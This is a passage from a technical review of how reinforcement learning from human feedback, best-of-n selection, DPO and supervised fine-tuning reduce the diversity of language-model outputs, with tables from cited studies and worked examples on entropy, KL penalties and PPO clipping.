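Sixteen identical summaries would have an n-gram score of at most about 1/16, or 0.06. The largest PPO model scored 0.07, so it wrote nearly the same summary of a given post every time. But across prompts, it matched the supervised model on all three diversity measures. A high across-prompt score is therefore not evidence that either PPO or best-of-n preserves variety for a single prompt.

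The OPT results are also less favourable to selection than the LLaMA results. Best-of-64 scored slightly below the supervised model on every measure at every size. It was clearly more varied than PPO at 125 million parameters, but slightly less varied at 6.7 billion. The differences at the largest size are only 0.01 or 0.02, too small to support a firm conclusion. The safest reading is that selection reduces across-prompt diversity little or not at all, and that the reduction from PPO varies from one model to another.

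Although the per-prompt figure is missing, theory limits how often best-of-n can repeat itself exactly. Best-of-n can't make any answer more than n times as likely, so two independent best-of-64 answers are identical at most 64², or about 4,000, times as often as two ordinary samples. For best-of-64 to collapse as PPO did in the largest model, about one in every few thousand pairs of ordinary samples would have to be identical. That is unlikely for whole summaries unless the sampling temperature is very low. A milder narrowing, in which the selected answers make the same points in different words, is quite possible, but nobody seems to have measured it in this setting.

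Kirk and colleagues do not make clear whether they measured the diversity of best-of-16 at a temperature of 0.7, as in their quality tests, or at 1, as for the other models. If they used 0.7, the lower temperature probably reduced its measured diversity relative to the other models. They also tested best-of-16 at temperature 1, where it won fewer comparisons than at 0.7, but they report only win rates for that test, not diversity.

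### Does the loss appear in other models and tasks?

On instruction following, Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful differences in diversity. PPO won more often than best-of-16 on this task, whereas the order was reversed for summaries. For this experiment they used models that another group had released, so both the task and the training differed from the summarisation experiment.

Sun, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compared PPO with supervised models on both kinds of task, using a learned reward model. They did not test best-of-n, because they were studying a way to make PPO's outputs more varied. They used four newer models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and drew ten answers at temperature 1 to each of 2,000 prompts. On the same Reddit summarisation task, ordinary PPO reduced per-prompt embedding distance by 23% to 47% and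 the length-adjusted n-gram score by 10% to 20%.

PPO reduced per-prompt diversity in every model that either group tested on summaries, but the size of the loss varied widely. In the OPT models, the loss was 69% to 87% measured by embedding distance and 80% to 91% measured by n-grams. Both groups used PPO with a KL penalty on the same task, so the differences must come from the base models or training details, and a single figure for the diversity lost to reinforcement learning would be misleading.

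Sun and colleagues did find a loss of diversity in instruction following, where embedding distance fell by 25% to 37%. The plain n-gram score fell in three of the models but rose from 0.215 to 0.235 in Gemma-7B, even though that model's answers became more alike in meaning. Kirk and colleagues' null result for this task may therefore reflect their particular models or measures, and it is weak evidence that PPO leaves longer answers as varied as before.

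### Why did a stronger KL penalty reduce diversity?

Kirk and colleagues trained LLaMA policies with the penalty coefficient β at 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1.0. Higher values gave lower per-prompt diversity and generally lower win rates. In theory, a stronger penalty should have restored some diversity, because it moves the optimal policy back towards the supervised reference model, which was much more varied than the PPO policy.

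If the strong penalty had held the policy near its starting point, diversity would have risen as win rates fell towards the supervised model's. A policy much narrower than the reference model is several nats away from it, and at β = 1 each nat cancels a full point of reward. The heavily penalised runs therefore probably scored worse on their own objective than the starting model did. This suggests that their low diversity came from failed optimisation rather than from the objective's optimum.

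Kirk and colleagues offer no explanation, but their settings suggest some possible causes, including the size of the updates. Their implementation adds the penalty to the reward of each sampled summary, then rescales the advantages in every batch to a standard spread. With a large β, most of the variation in reward comes from the penalty, which is a noisy estimate from single samples. Rescaling also keeps the updates from shrinking as the policy nears its target, so it may overshoot repeatedly. They don't report retuning the learning rate for each β, and a rate that works at 0.05 could be too high at 1.0.

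Another possible explanation is that the policy drifts towards predictable text. For one sampled summary, the penalty is β × (log π − log π_ref), which is smaller when the summary is more probable under the reference model. The log π term should offset this by raising the penalty when the policy concentrates on a few outputs. If training doesn't follow that term accurately, the policy could settle on the most predictable summaries, which would lower both variety and win rates.

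A third possibility is that the trend is due to chance. The error bars in the sweep show variation between prompts, not between repeated training runs, and one unstable run could change the trend. The final KL divergence at each β would help distinguish these explanations, but Kirk and colleagues plot it only for their main run.

Sun and colleagues obtained the expected result with a much smaller change in β. Raising it from 0.05 to 0.075 for Gemma-2B increased diversity and lowered reward, both for ordinary PPO and for their modified version. The results may differ because the next value above 0.05 in the earlier sweep was ten times as large, and a modest increase may work as intended while a large one disrupts training. The effect of β can also depend on the training method. In *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024), one method ended up further from the reference model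 than another under the same penalty when β was 0.25 or higher.

### Other training algorithms, and the problem of length

PPO is only one way to train against a reward model. Ahmadian and colleagues compared several, all using the same learned reward model. One was REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, which treats the whole answer as a single action. RLOO is a version of REINFORCE that draws k answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the others. RAFT is a form of rejection-sampling fine-tuning that repeatedly trains the model on the best of k answers. They also tested DPO, which learns directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

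Ahmadian and colleagues report the following scores for LLaMA 7B models trained on a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. The last column is calculated from their figures.

| Method | Win rate | Mean length (tokens) | Distinct single tokens ÷ total | Distinct pairs ÷ total | Distinct tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 32.0% | 16.5 | 0.34 | 0.60 | 5.6 |
| Token-level policy gradient | 52.3% | 39.1 | 0.15 | 0.54 | 5.9 |
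| REINFORCE | 55.3% | 47.2 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 6.1 |
| RAFT, k = 2 | 58.4% | 52.8 | 0.12 | 0.47 | 6.3 |
| RLOO, k = 2 | 62.2% | 58.6 | 0.11 | 0.44 | 6.4 |
| RLOO, k = 4 | 64.1% | 60.6 | 0.10 | 0.43 | 6.1 |
| RAFT, k = 4 | 63.3% | 62.4 | 0.10 | 0.43 | 6.2 |
| DPO | 61.9% | 104.4 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 8.4 |

PPO scored much higher on diversity than the other methods, but the scores are plain n-gram ratios with no correction for length, and PPO's answers averaged only 16.5 tokens. Ranking the methods from shortest to longest answers gives the same order as ranking them from highest to lowest diversity.

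The scores must describe the whole set of test answers, because a ratio of 0.10 within one 60-token answer would mean it had only six distinct tokens. Multiplying the ratio by the average answer length therefore gives the number of distinct tokens in the set divided by the number of answers. PPO ranks last on this measure. However, the measure has the opposite bias, since longer answers have more room for new words. Cutting all the answers to the same length before measuring them would give a fairer ranking.

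The comparison between RAFT and RLOO at k = 4 largely avoids the problem, because their answers were of similar length. Both scored 0.10 and 0.43, and their win rates were within one percentage point. So training on selected answers and training by policy gradient produced equally varied vocabulary. These scores don't show how much repeated answers to one prompt vary, because Ahmadian and colleagues by default took the most probable token at every step, which produces one fixed answer per prompt. The comparison also doesn't test best-of-n itself, since RAFT changes the model's weights.

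PPO was by far the weakest method in these experiments and produced very short answers. Its low win rate also affects how to interpret Kirk and colleagues' work, because a comparison between best-of-n and PPO may partly measure how well a particular PPO implementation worked.

### A small test of best-of-2

In their work on watermarking, Verma and colleagues tested whether selection reduces vocabulary. They compared single watermarked answers with the better of two, as scored by a learned reward model. They measured vocabulary by dividing the number of different words across all answers by the total number of words. Best-of-2 raised this ratio by about 3% for Llama-3.1-8B under each of two watermarking schemes, but lowered it for Phi-3-mini by 6% under one scheme and 4% under the other.

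These changes are small and go in both directions, as expected from best-of-2, which can move the distribution by at most 0.19 nats. The ratio isn't adjusted for length, so a reward model that favours longer or shorter answers could have caused the changes. All outputs carried watermarks, and the test had no reinforcement-learning condition.

Verma and colleagues argue that variety across a whole dataset matters most because it is what users experience. That is true for someone who asks many different questions, but someone who asks for ten story ideas, or a class of students who all submit the same essay prompt, will notice per-prompt diversity. Verma and colleagues accept that selection narrows the answers to a single prompt "by definition", but they didn't measure by how much. Selection doesn't always have this effect, since best-of-2 increased the entropy in the five-answer example above.

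### Evidence from image generators

Studies of image generation have come closer to a direct comparison. *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (2025) includes both reinforcement learning and a search method that runs during image generation, with the same learned model of aesthetic quality as the reward. It measures the visual distance between images within and across prompts. The search method is more elaborate than best-of-n but also leaves the model's weights unchanged. The sample images from two of the trained models come from the last checkpoint before "significant collapse".

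How much training reduces diversity also depends on the algorithm. In *A Simple and Effective Reinforcement Learning Method for Text-to-Image Diffusion Fine-tuning* (2025), PPO gave the least diverse images on all four animal prompts, again with an aesthetic reward. LOOP, a variant that draws several images for each prompt during training, reached a higher reward with more diversity. Drawing more images per prompt improved both reward and diversity. Four prompts are very few, but the result is a reason not to assume that PPO's loss of diversity is typical of all policy-gradient training.

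*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (November 2026) compares best-of-n with a trained image model, although it measures correctness instead of diversity and the training used a verifiable reward. When a separate vision-language model chose the best of sixteen images, its choice satisfied both automatic judges 9.3 percentage points less often than a single image from the trained model. Human judges found gaps of 5.5 and 6.5 points. A judge similar to the training reward exaggerated the gap, and one similar to the model choosing the images showed no gap. Comparing diversity at equal quality would raise the same problem, because the choice of judge would affect which n makes best-of-n match the trained model's quality.

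### How to make the comparison fair

Lambert notes that comparisons between best-of-n and trained policies can be valid even though best-of-n doesn't change the model, and that researchers can measure KL distance for both. Matching best-of-n to a finished PPO policy by KL distance may be impossible in practice, because best-of-n would need about nine million candidates to move 15 nats from the reference model. It would be more practical to save PPO checkpoints early in training, when the policy has moved only one or two nats, and compare those with best-of-4 to best-of-16.

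A second comparison at equal quality would still be necessary, because a trained model could match best-of-n on KL divergence but produce worse answers. Best-of-n gets close to the highest win rate possible at a given KL divergence, and a real training run may reach a lower one. Both comparisons would need the same sampling temperature, answers of similar length and several training runs.

The missing per-prompt measurement could be made for 500 prompts with 16,000 generations instead of 128,000. Embedding distance compares answers in pairs, and a pair of best-of-16 answers requires 32 candidates. Researchers could draw 32 candidates per prompt, split them at random into two groups of 16, record the distance between the two winners, and average over many random splits. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* estimates accuracy in a similar way, by averaging over subsets of a fixed pool.

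Even with these controls, comparing finished outputs would show only how much further each method reduces the diversity of the reference model's outputs. Both methods start from this model, which has usually been through supervised training, so the outputs of both lack any variety lost at that stage.

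## At which stage of training is diversity lost?

Developers usually build a chat assistant in stages. Pretraining on a large body of text produces the base model, supervised fine-tuning teaches that model to imitate example answers, and training on preferences or rewards comes last. Someone who finds the finished assistant repetitive can't tell from its answers which stage caused the repetition.

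### The text-davinci-002 dispute

In November 2022, janus, a pseudonymous researcher at the AI safety company Conjecture, described odd behaviour in text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. When janus asked for a random number between 0 and 100, the original GPT-3 spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42, but text-davinci-002 put much more on 97 than on any other number. When janus asked "Are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 often gave nearly the same reply, that there is no single answer.

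The original title of Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022) attributed the collapse in text-davinci-002 to RLHF. In a later correction, janus reports evidence from several credible sources that OpenAI hadn't used RLHF on this model. According to Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?*, OpenAI made text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning on human-written answers and highly scored model samples. It used PPO against a reward model only for the next version, text-davinci-003. The earlier method resembles rejection-sampling fine-tuning, with human raters in place of the reward model. Reinforcement learning may still have contributed indirectly, because OpenAI described the samples as the best completions from all its models, some of which it had trained with PPO.

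Other researchers at Conjecture then gave the random-number prompt to text-davinci-003, which did not collapse onto 97. Across four prompts, they found that the base model did not consistently have higher entropy than the two fine-tuned ones. The test measured only the entropy of one token, the chosen number, so it could not detect whether every poem a model writes has the same form and mood. At least one user who had written poetry with both fine-tuned models found text-davinci-003 far more uniform.

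Hamilton (2024), in *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration*, compared 1,458 stories from each of three OpenAI models. The prompts varied the supposed author's gender, ethnicity, education and other traits. A topic model, which groups texts by shared vocabulary, found little repetition in stories from davinci-instruct-beta, a supervised model, or from text-davinci-003. It found much more in stories from gpt-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI had tuned further for conversation. In those stories, the names Amara, Rachel and Mary recurred regardless of the supposed author's traits. Hamilton suspects "overalignment", but text-davinci-003 had also been through RLHF, and the comparison doesn't show which later training step reduced diversity.

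People continued to cite the original post as evidence about reinforcement learning. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites it for the claim that models fine-tuned this way often show mode collapse. The claim had other support, as *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists four earlier papers in which reinforcement learning reduced the diversity of a model's samples. In the post and the replies to it, however, nobody could follow one model through its whole training.

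### Diversity after each stage

To find the stage at which a model loses diversity, researchers need a saved copy, or checkpoint, of the same model after every stage of training. The Allen Institute for AI publishes these for its Olmo 3 models. Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 of them, all with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks that included summarisation, programming, mathematics, fiction and contested questions. They drew 16 answers to each prompt at a temperature of 0.6.

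The checkpoints form three lines that start from the same base model. Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, and their supervised stage used about 2.3 million examples from only two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct models answer directly, and their supervised stage used about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources. Both lines then went through DPO, followed by reinforcement learning. For the six RL-Zero models, the developers skipped the first two stages and applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

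The table gives the average change in embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's value.

| | Supervised | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Nearly all the loss came before reinforcement learning. Instruct lost 66 points, 38 of them at the supervised stage and 23 at DPO. In the Think line, reinforcement learning slightly increased diversity, mainly in code and summaries.

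The developers started Instruct's supervised stage from the Think model, which had already finished its own supervised stage, so the figure of −38 for Instruct reflects both stages. The second stage used broader data and raised diversity from 38% to 62% of the base model's level. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the breadth of the data matters more than the training method, and they advise against training on the outputs of only one or two models when variety is important. Their evidence is a correlation, since the two datasets also differ in format and content, and nobody has yet varied only the number of sources.

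A developer who replaced Instruct's last stage with best-of-n selection would be sampling from the DPO checkpoint, which has only 39% of the base model's diversity. This would avoid an average loss of five points, minus whatever diversity selection itself removes.

The averages combine tasks with very different losses. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, reinforcement learning reduced Instruct's diversity by 37% of the base model's level, a larger drop than DPO caused in either line on any task. Think's diversity fell most on questions where people disagree or hold misconceptions, by 78% on PRISM and 79% on TruthfulQA, a test built around common false beliefs.

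A second study, *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026), found a loss at every stage. It measures how surprising each new answer is to a model that has read the previous ones. On OLMo-2-7B, from the preceding generation of the same family, this measure fell after supervised training, again after DPO, and again after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The drops appeared on two sets of open-ended prompts and remained when the answers were matched for length. Reinforcement learning therefore does not always produce the small gain seen in the Think line. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the gain occurred because the Think model was already about as narrow as it could get.

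They also checked whether reasoning before answering makes the answers more alike. Starting each reply with an empty reasoning section made the Think models answer at once. Accuracy dropped by 18% on GSM8K and by 32% on HumanEval, a programming test, but diversity stayed almost the same. The largest gain in diversity was in fiction, where embedding distance rose by 0.046, compared with the 0.34 that the Think line had lost. So the narrowing is in the weights, and a user can't undo it by switching off the reasoning. The measurements cover only final answers, so the reasoning itself may be more varied than the answers are.

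### Do these results apply to learned reward models?

The last stage of Olmo 3's training differs from classic RLHF in two ways that affect diversity, because the developers used no KL penalty and most of the reward came from automatic checks. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that mathematics answers earned 1 if they matched the reference and 0 otherwise, and that the developers scored programs on test cases.

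Not all of the rewards were verifiable, although Karouzos and colleagues describe them that way. About 20% of the Think prompts and 29% of the Instruct prompts were general chat, for which another language model, Qwen3 32B, gave each answer a score between 0 and 1. It had a reference answer for some of these prompts and judged quality without one for the rest. Unlike a reward model, though, this judge had not been trained on pairs of answers.

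The type of reward matters because an automatic check usually gives correct answers the same score, whereas a learned reward model nearly always scores one of them highest. Olmo 3's training on mathematics and code therefore put little pressure on it to favour one correct answer over the others.

The KL penalty preserves diversity only if the reference model is itself diverse. If supervised training has already narrowed that model, the penalty keeps the policy close to a narrow distribution. Karouzos and colleagues propose that training the Think model without the penalty let it recover answers that earlier stages had suppressed, but they didn't train a version with the penalty to test this.

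The 93% retained by the RL-Zero models may partly reflect how little these models changed, which would make it weaker evidence that reinforcement learning does little harm on its own. On GSM8K they answered between 50% and 61% of problems correctly at the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. In fiction they kept about all of the base model's diversity and won only about half of their comparisons with it. A training run that barely improves the answers would probably also leave their variety intact. A fairer test would compare RL-Zero and supervised models of the same quality.

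The reward also affected how much diversity the models in this group kept. The model rewarded for following formatting instructions kept 99% of the base model's diversity on average, and the models rewarded for working code kept 88%.

The DPO column also doesn't show the effect of human preferences. *Olmo 3* reports that in Think's preference pairs, the preferred answer always came from Qwen 3 32B and the rejected one from a model about a fiftieth of its size. Instruct was trained on pairs of this kind and on others judged by a GPT model. At this stage, the models may partly have learned just to write like Qwen.

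Kirk and colleagues found that PPO with a learned reward model removed most of the per-prompt diversity. Their supervised model had learned from human-written summaries and was still varied when PPO began, so it had far more diversity to lose. The two results are compatible because supervised training on narrow data can remove most of a model's diversity before any reinforcement learning, and PPO against a learned reward can do the same to a model that has kept it. No one has yet measured how the loss would divide between the training stages of a current chat model with a learned reward.

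### Fewer wrong answers or fewer kinds of right answer?

Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes, so Karouzos and colleagues also measured the diversity of correct answers separately on six tasks. As an invented example, suppose that during training the embedding distance over all answers falls from 0.30 to 0.10, and the distance over correct answers falls from 0.21 to 0.09. The drop among correct answers (0.12) is 60% of the total drop (0.20). They would call this 60% genuine narrowing and attribute the other 40% to quality control, meaning the removal of errors.

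Genuine narrowing accounted for 57% to 64% of the diversity loss in mathematics, 38% on MBPP (a set of short programming tasks), and under 10% on HumanEval.

The low figure for HumanEval may understate the loss of diversity. When Karouzos and colleagues compared the structure of correct programs directly, Think's HumanEval solutions had an average distance of 0.53, on a scale where 0 means the same components and 1 means none in common. They describe these programs as homogeneous and the base and RL-Zero models' programs as diverse, but the 0.89 they give for the diverse programs comes from MBPP, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable. The method of splitting the loss also has a weakness, because a prompt contributes to the distance over correct answers only if the model answered it correctly at least twice. The base model's average may therefore leave out harder prompts that the trained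 model's average includes.

The base model didn't have many distinct correct answers to lose. Its correct answers amounted to about 1.7 effective answers on the Vendi score, and those of the finished models to between 1.3 and 1.6 on most of these tasks.

Best-of-n with an accurate scorer also removes errors, so a trained model shouldn't count as worse merely because it makes fewer mistakes. The comparison depends on how much each method narrows the range of good answers. This narrowing is hard to isolate in stories, because nobody can check them for correctness. Think and Instruct both lost about 63% of the base model's diversity in fiction, yet a language-model judge preferred their stories more than 97% of the time.

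### Counting only outputs of adequate quality

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, argue that diversity matters little if the outputs are bad, so they include quality in their measurement. They wrote 108 programming tasks that specify only the input format, such as a list of tuples of four numbers, and let the model choose what the program does. Each model wrote 32 programs per task. A program is valid if it runs without errors and returns something on every test input. Two valid programs count as having the same meaning if they return identical outputs on all of those inputs, even if their code differs.

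Effective semantic diversity, in its simplest form, is the number of distinct valid programs divided by 32. The main comparisons instead use the share of pairs of programs that differ. Two invalid programs count as the same, but a valid and an invalid one count as different, so if half the programs are invalid and all the valid ones do the same thing, the score is still 0.52.

The fiction test used 100 writing prompts. GPT-4.1 mini rated the quality of each story and the similarity of pairs of stories. A pair's score is the product of the two quality ratings and the dissimilarity of the stories.

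The next table compares models after reinforcement learning with supervised models. Effect sizes are in standard deviations, and a positive value means the reinforcement-learning models scored higher.

| | Code, all outputs | Code, valid outputs only | Fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | +3.19 | – | +5.79 |
| Effective semantic diversity | +2.49 | −3.12 | +2.76 |
| Diversity without regard to quality | −2.29 | −2.25 | −4.67 |

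The models after reinforcement learning produced more distinct working programs in 32 attempts because more of their programs worked, but there was more repetition among those working programs. The preference-tuned model is therefore better for someone who pays for every sample and wants many usable ideas, though the supervised one may give more variety when failures are easy to discard, as in best-of-n.

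In fiction, the outcome depends heavily on the formula, which multiplies the quality of both stories by their dissimilarity. Two entirely different stories of quality 0.4 score 0.4 × 0.4 × 1, or 0.16, while two stories of quality 0.8 with a dissimilarity of 0.3 score 0.19. Doubling the quality of both stories quadruples the score, which outweighs a large loss of variety. A reader who wants ten different plots might weigh quality and variety differently.

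These results are also weak evidence about learned reward models. Shypula and colleagues included Llama 2 chat models, which Meta trained by PPO against learned rewards, but left them out of the table to avoid pairing Meta's preference-tuned models with another developer's supervised models. The table therefore covers only three Tülu 3 models, each tested with three prompt formats. Their reinforcement learning used verifiable rewards and came after DPO, so the measured effect includes that of DPO. The Llama 2 chat models appear only in the comparison with base models, where effective diversity was again higher after training, but that comparison can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of the supervised stage before it.

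### Collapsed defaults and lost steerability

Repeated sampling measures what a model writes when the prompt leaves the choice open. A model that favours one view by default but can still argue another on request has lost much less. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested whether models keep this ability after training. They used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, one for each end of a cultural scale such as individualism and collectivism. They trained models to favour one end and recorded their answers both by default and when told which side to take.

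Supervised training alone was enough to make the models' default answers one-sided. Within a small fraction of the first pass through the data, the models chose the trained side on nearly all new questions, including those about work and family, which the training had left out. As training continued, they also stopped following instructions to take the other side. DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on Llama 3.1 had the same two effects. At a fixed number of steps, weaker regularisation towards the starting model reduced steerability further.

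The RLHF runs are among the few recent ones that use a learned reward model and a KL penalty. Each question had only two possible answers, so Dierking and colleagues could compute the average reward and its gradient exactly instead of estimating them from samples. Sampling noise therefore can't explain the collapse. However, they usually trained on preferences that unanimously favored one side, so a one-sided default was the intended result. Real preference data mix many raters and topics, and the loss of diversity may be much milder there.

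The models had largely stopped recognising the other side's answer. When asked only which of two answers expressed a given view, they failed at about the same point in training as steering did. Cases where a model recognised the answer but did not give it when steered were much rarer. In Llama 3.1, a short round of supervised training on these recognition questions brought both recognition and steering back from near zero to over 90%, while the model mostly kept its trained default answers. The recognition and steering prompts had similar wording, which may account for part of the recovery. The loss came later in free-form answers, and some checkpoints that no longer picked the opposing option could still argue for it in their own words.

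Best-of-n can't cause this kind of loss, because it doesn't change the reference model's weights. A one-sided reward model would still discard the opposing answer whenever the candidates included both, but a user with access to the reference model could get that answer by asking for it directly.

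## Why does policy-gradient training narrow the model as it runs?

Best-of-n draws its candidates from the same reference model for every request, so the millionth set of candidates is as varied as the first. A policy-gradient run draws each batch of answers from a model that the previous batch has already changed. The run repeats three steps:

1. The model writes a batch of answers, most of which it already favours.
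2. The algorithm makes the answers with above-average scores more likely. An answer that didn't come up can't earn an increase, and it usually loses a little probability to those that did.
3. The updated model writes the next batch, which contains more of the earlier winners and fewer alternatives.

The effect compounds. Suppose a developer trained the rainbow model to reproduce the output of best-of-4 exactly, and then ran best-of-4 on the new model. Blue's share would rise from 30% to 76% in the first round and to 99.7% in the second. Two rounds of best-of-4 have the same effect as one round of best-of-16, and ten rounds have the same effect as selecting from about a million candidates. A single policy-gradient update changes the model much less than a round of best-of-4 does, but a run may contain thousands of updates.

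This loop isn't specific to reinforcement learning. In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) prove that if correct answers earn 1, wrong ones earn 0 and there is no KL penalty, a basic policy-gradient step is the same as a step of supervised training on the correct answers the model has just written. Repeated rejection-sampling fine-tuning therefore runs the same loop, which fits Ahmadian and colleagues' finding that it left the vocabulary no more varied than a policy-gradient method did.

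### How one of two equally good answers takes over

Suppose a prompt has two answers, A and B, that both earn a reward of 1, and the model starts out equally likely to choose either. Each update uses one sampled answer and its raw reward, without subtracting an average. With a learning rate of 0.5 on the answers' logits (the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities), drawing A raises the log-odds of A by B's current probability, and drawing B lowers them by A's current probability.

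Suppose the first draw is A. The log-odds of A rise from 0 to 0.5, and its probability rises from 50% to 62%. The second draw has a 62% chance of being A, which would raise A's probability to 71%, and a 38% chance of being B, which would lower it to 47%. The push towards A is smaller than the push towards B but more likely, so the two cancel exactly in the average log-odds. The update therefore has no tendency to favour A or to restore the even split.

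Entropy still falls, from 0.69 nats at the start to 0.66 after the first update, whichever answer is drawn, and to an average of 0.64 after the second. A large lead is hard to reverse. Once A has reached 99%, B is drawn about once in a hundred times, and drawing it raises its probability only from 1% to 2.6%. B would have taken over if the early draws had favored it.

Wang and colleagues prove a more general version. Once the model stops giving wrong answers, the expected KL divergence between the uniform distribution over correct answers and the model's distribution never decreases from one training step to the next. They also trained a one-layer network to find paths through a 100-node graph, using an automatic check as the reward. After the network reached 100% accuracy on the training pairs of endpoints, it kept losing alternative paths until it produced only one for each pair.

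The two-answer example would freeze under GRPO, which subtracts the group's average reward. Both answers score 1, so both advantages are zero and the weights don't change. The loop starts again if the model sometimes gives a third answer that is wrong. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive how the ratio between two answers changes under idealised training without sampling noise:

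d/dt log(p_A/p_B) = p_A × advantage_A − p_B × advantage_B.

Suppose that A has a probability of 40%, B has 30% and the wrong answer has 30%. The average reward is 0.7, so A and B both have an advantage of 0.3. The right-hand side is 0.12 − 0.09, which is positive, so A becomes more likely relative to B even though the two earn the same reward. A starts out 1.3 times as likely as B. Solving the equations shows that it is 2.6 times as likely by the time the wrong answer has fallen to 1%, and about 15 times as likely at 0.01%, which takes far longer to reach.

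Sinha and colleagues go too far in calling the collapse inevitable and blaming it on the objective of maximising expected reward, because their equation also assumes plain gradient steps on the logits. The natural policy gradient, a variant that corrects each step for how much it changes the distribution, multiplies every answer's probability by an exponential of its advantage and then renormalises, so two answers with equal rewards keep exactly the same ratio of probabilities. Real training follows neither rule precisely, since its optimisers rescale the gradients and all answers share the same model weights.

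### When an update lowers entropy

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, give a formula for the change in entropy at a single choice of token. For the natural policy gradient it is

change in entropy ≈ −η × Cov(log π(a), A(a)),

where η is the step size, A(a) is the advantage of token a, and the covariance is taken over tokens drawn from the current model. Entropy falls when the likelier tokens also tend to have higher advantages. For the plain policy gradient, π(a) × A(a) replaces A(a), which gives likely tokens more weight.

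We can apply the rule to the rainbow example by treating each colour as one token. The average score is 1.0, so the advantages are 0 for red, 0.2 for blue, −0.1 for green and −0.4 for violet. The covariance is +0.05, mainly because violet is rare and has a low score. A natural-gradient step with η = 1 lowers the entropy from 1.28 to 1.22 nats. If blue and violet swapped scores, the covariance would be −0.02 and the same step would raise the entropy slightly.

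*Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) sorts individual updates into four cases. A token usually counts as likely here if its surprise, −log π(a), is below the entropy of the distribution it comes from.

| | Likely token | Rare token |
|---|---|---|
| Positive advantage | Entropy falls | Entropy rises |
| Negative advantage | Entropy rises | Entropy falls |

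Training therefore tends to narrow the distribution, because a capable model's confident answers are usually right. It could widen the distribution if rare answers were usually the good ones. Cui and colleagues recorded the covariance while training Qwen2.5-7B on an automatic check, with one update per batch. It was large at the start, when entropy was dropping fastest, then shrank but stayed positive. It was also higher on easy prompts than on hard ones. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption*, a 2026 paper on training agents, uses the same relation to prove that entropy rises whenever the covariance between an answer's log-probability and its rate of change is negative.

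The derivation of the covariance rule assumes that every token in every context has its own adjustable logit, but in a real network one update changes the logits in many contexts at once. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) derive a more general expression in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* that includes the overlap between different tokens' gradients. When that overlap is zero, the expression reduces to a version of the covariance rule. The covariance rule may therefore predict the direction of the change in entropy better than its size.

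### What clipping adds

PPO and GRPO often take several updates from one batch. To keep the model from moving too far, they compare each sampled token's current probability with its probability when the model generated the batch. If a token with a positive advantage has become more than 20% likelier (the usual limit), it stops contributing to updates for the rest of the batch. The same happens to a token with a negative advantage that has become more than 20% less likely.

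*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) shows that the upper limit, which clips positive updates, lowers entropy, while the lower limit, which clips negative updates, raises it. Both limits are relative to a token's starting probability, so rare tokens reach them first. With a 20% limit, a token at 1% reaches the upper limit at 1.2%, but a token at 90% can never reach it, because a 20% increase would take its probability above 100%. The upper limit therefore mostly holds back promising rare tokens and lets common ones keep growing, while the lower limit protects rare tokens from disappearing.

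Park and colleagues isolate the effect of clipping by analysing random rewards, which are unrelated to answer quality. With these rewards, the ordinary part of the entropy change averages to zero, so only the effect of clipping remains. Their result requires a distribution in which a few tokens hold most of the probability, as is typical of pretrained language models, and the direction of the change could differ for other distributions. They report that training on random rewards lowered entropy across a broad set of model families, so a model can become narrower even when the reward doesn't favour any answer.

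*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested the limits with a verifiable reward by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems with several versions of GRPO. Before training, the model's entropy was about 0.37 nats per token. The accuracy column gives the average over five mathematics tests, on which the untrained model scored 20.4%.

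| Version | Entropy (nats per token) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard limits (20% up, 20% down) | 0.018 | 45.0% |
| Upper limit raised to 28% | 0.539 | 44.0% |
| Lower limit loosened to 28% | 0.016 | 43.9% |
| Lower limit tightened to 12% | 0.047 | 42.2% |
| No clipping | 0.067 | 45.0% |
| Only tokens with advantages of zero or more | 0.015 | 42.3% |
| Only tokens with advantages of zero or less | 0.884 | 42.7% |
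| Bonus for entropy whenever it falls below its starting level | 0.309 | 45.4% |

The first four rows are consistent with Park and colleagues' analysis. The run without clipping still lost more than four-fifths of its entropy, so clipping speeds up the collapse but isn't its only cause. Separating the updates by advantage suggests that positive updates are the main cause. A positive update raises the probability of the sampled token, which is usually one the model already favoured, and lowers the probability of the alternatives. Negative updates do the reverse, and a model trained only on them ended with more than twice its original entropy.

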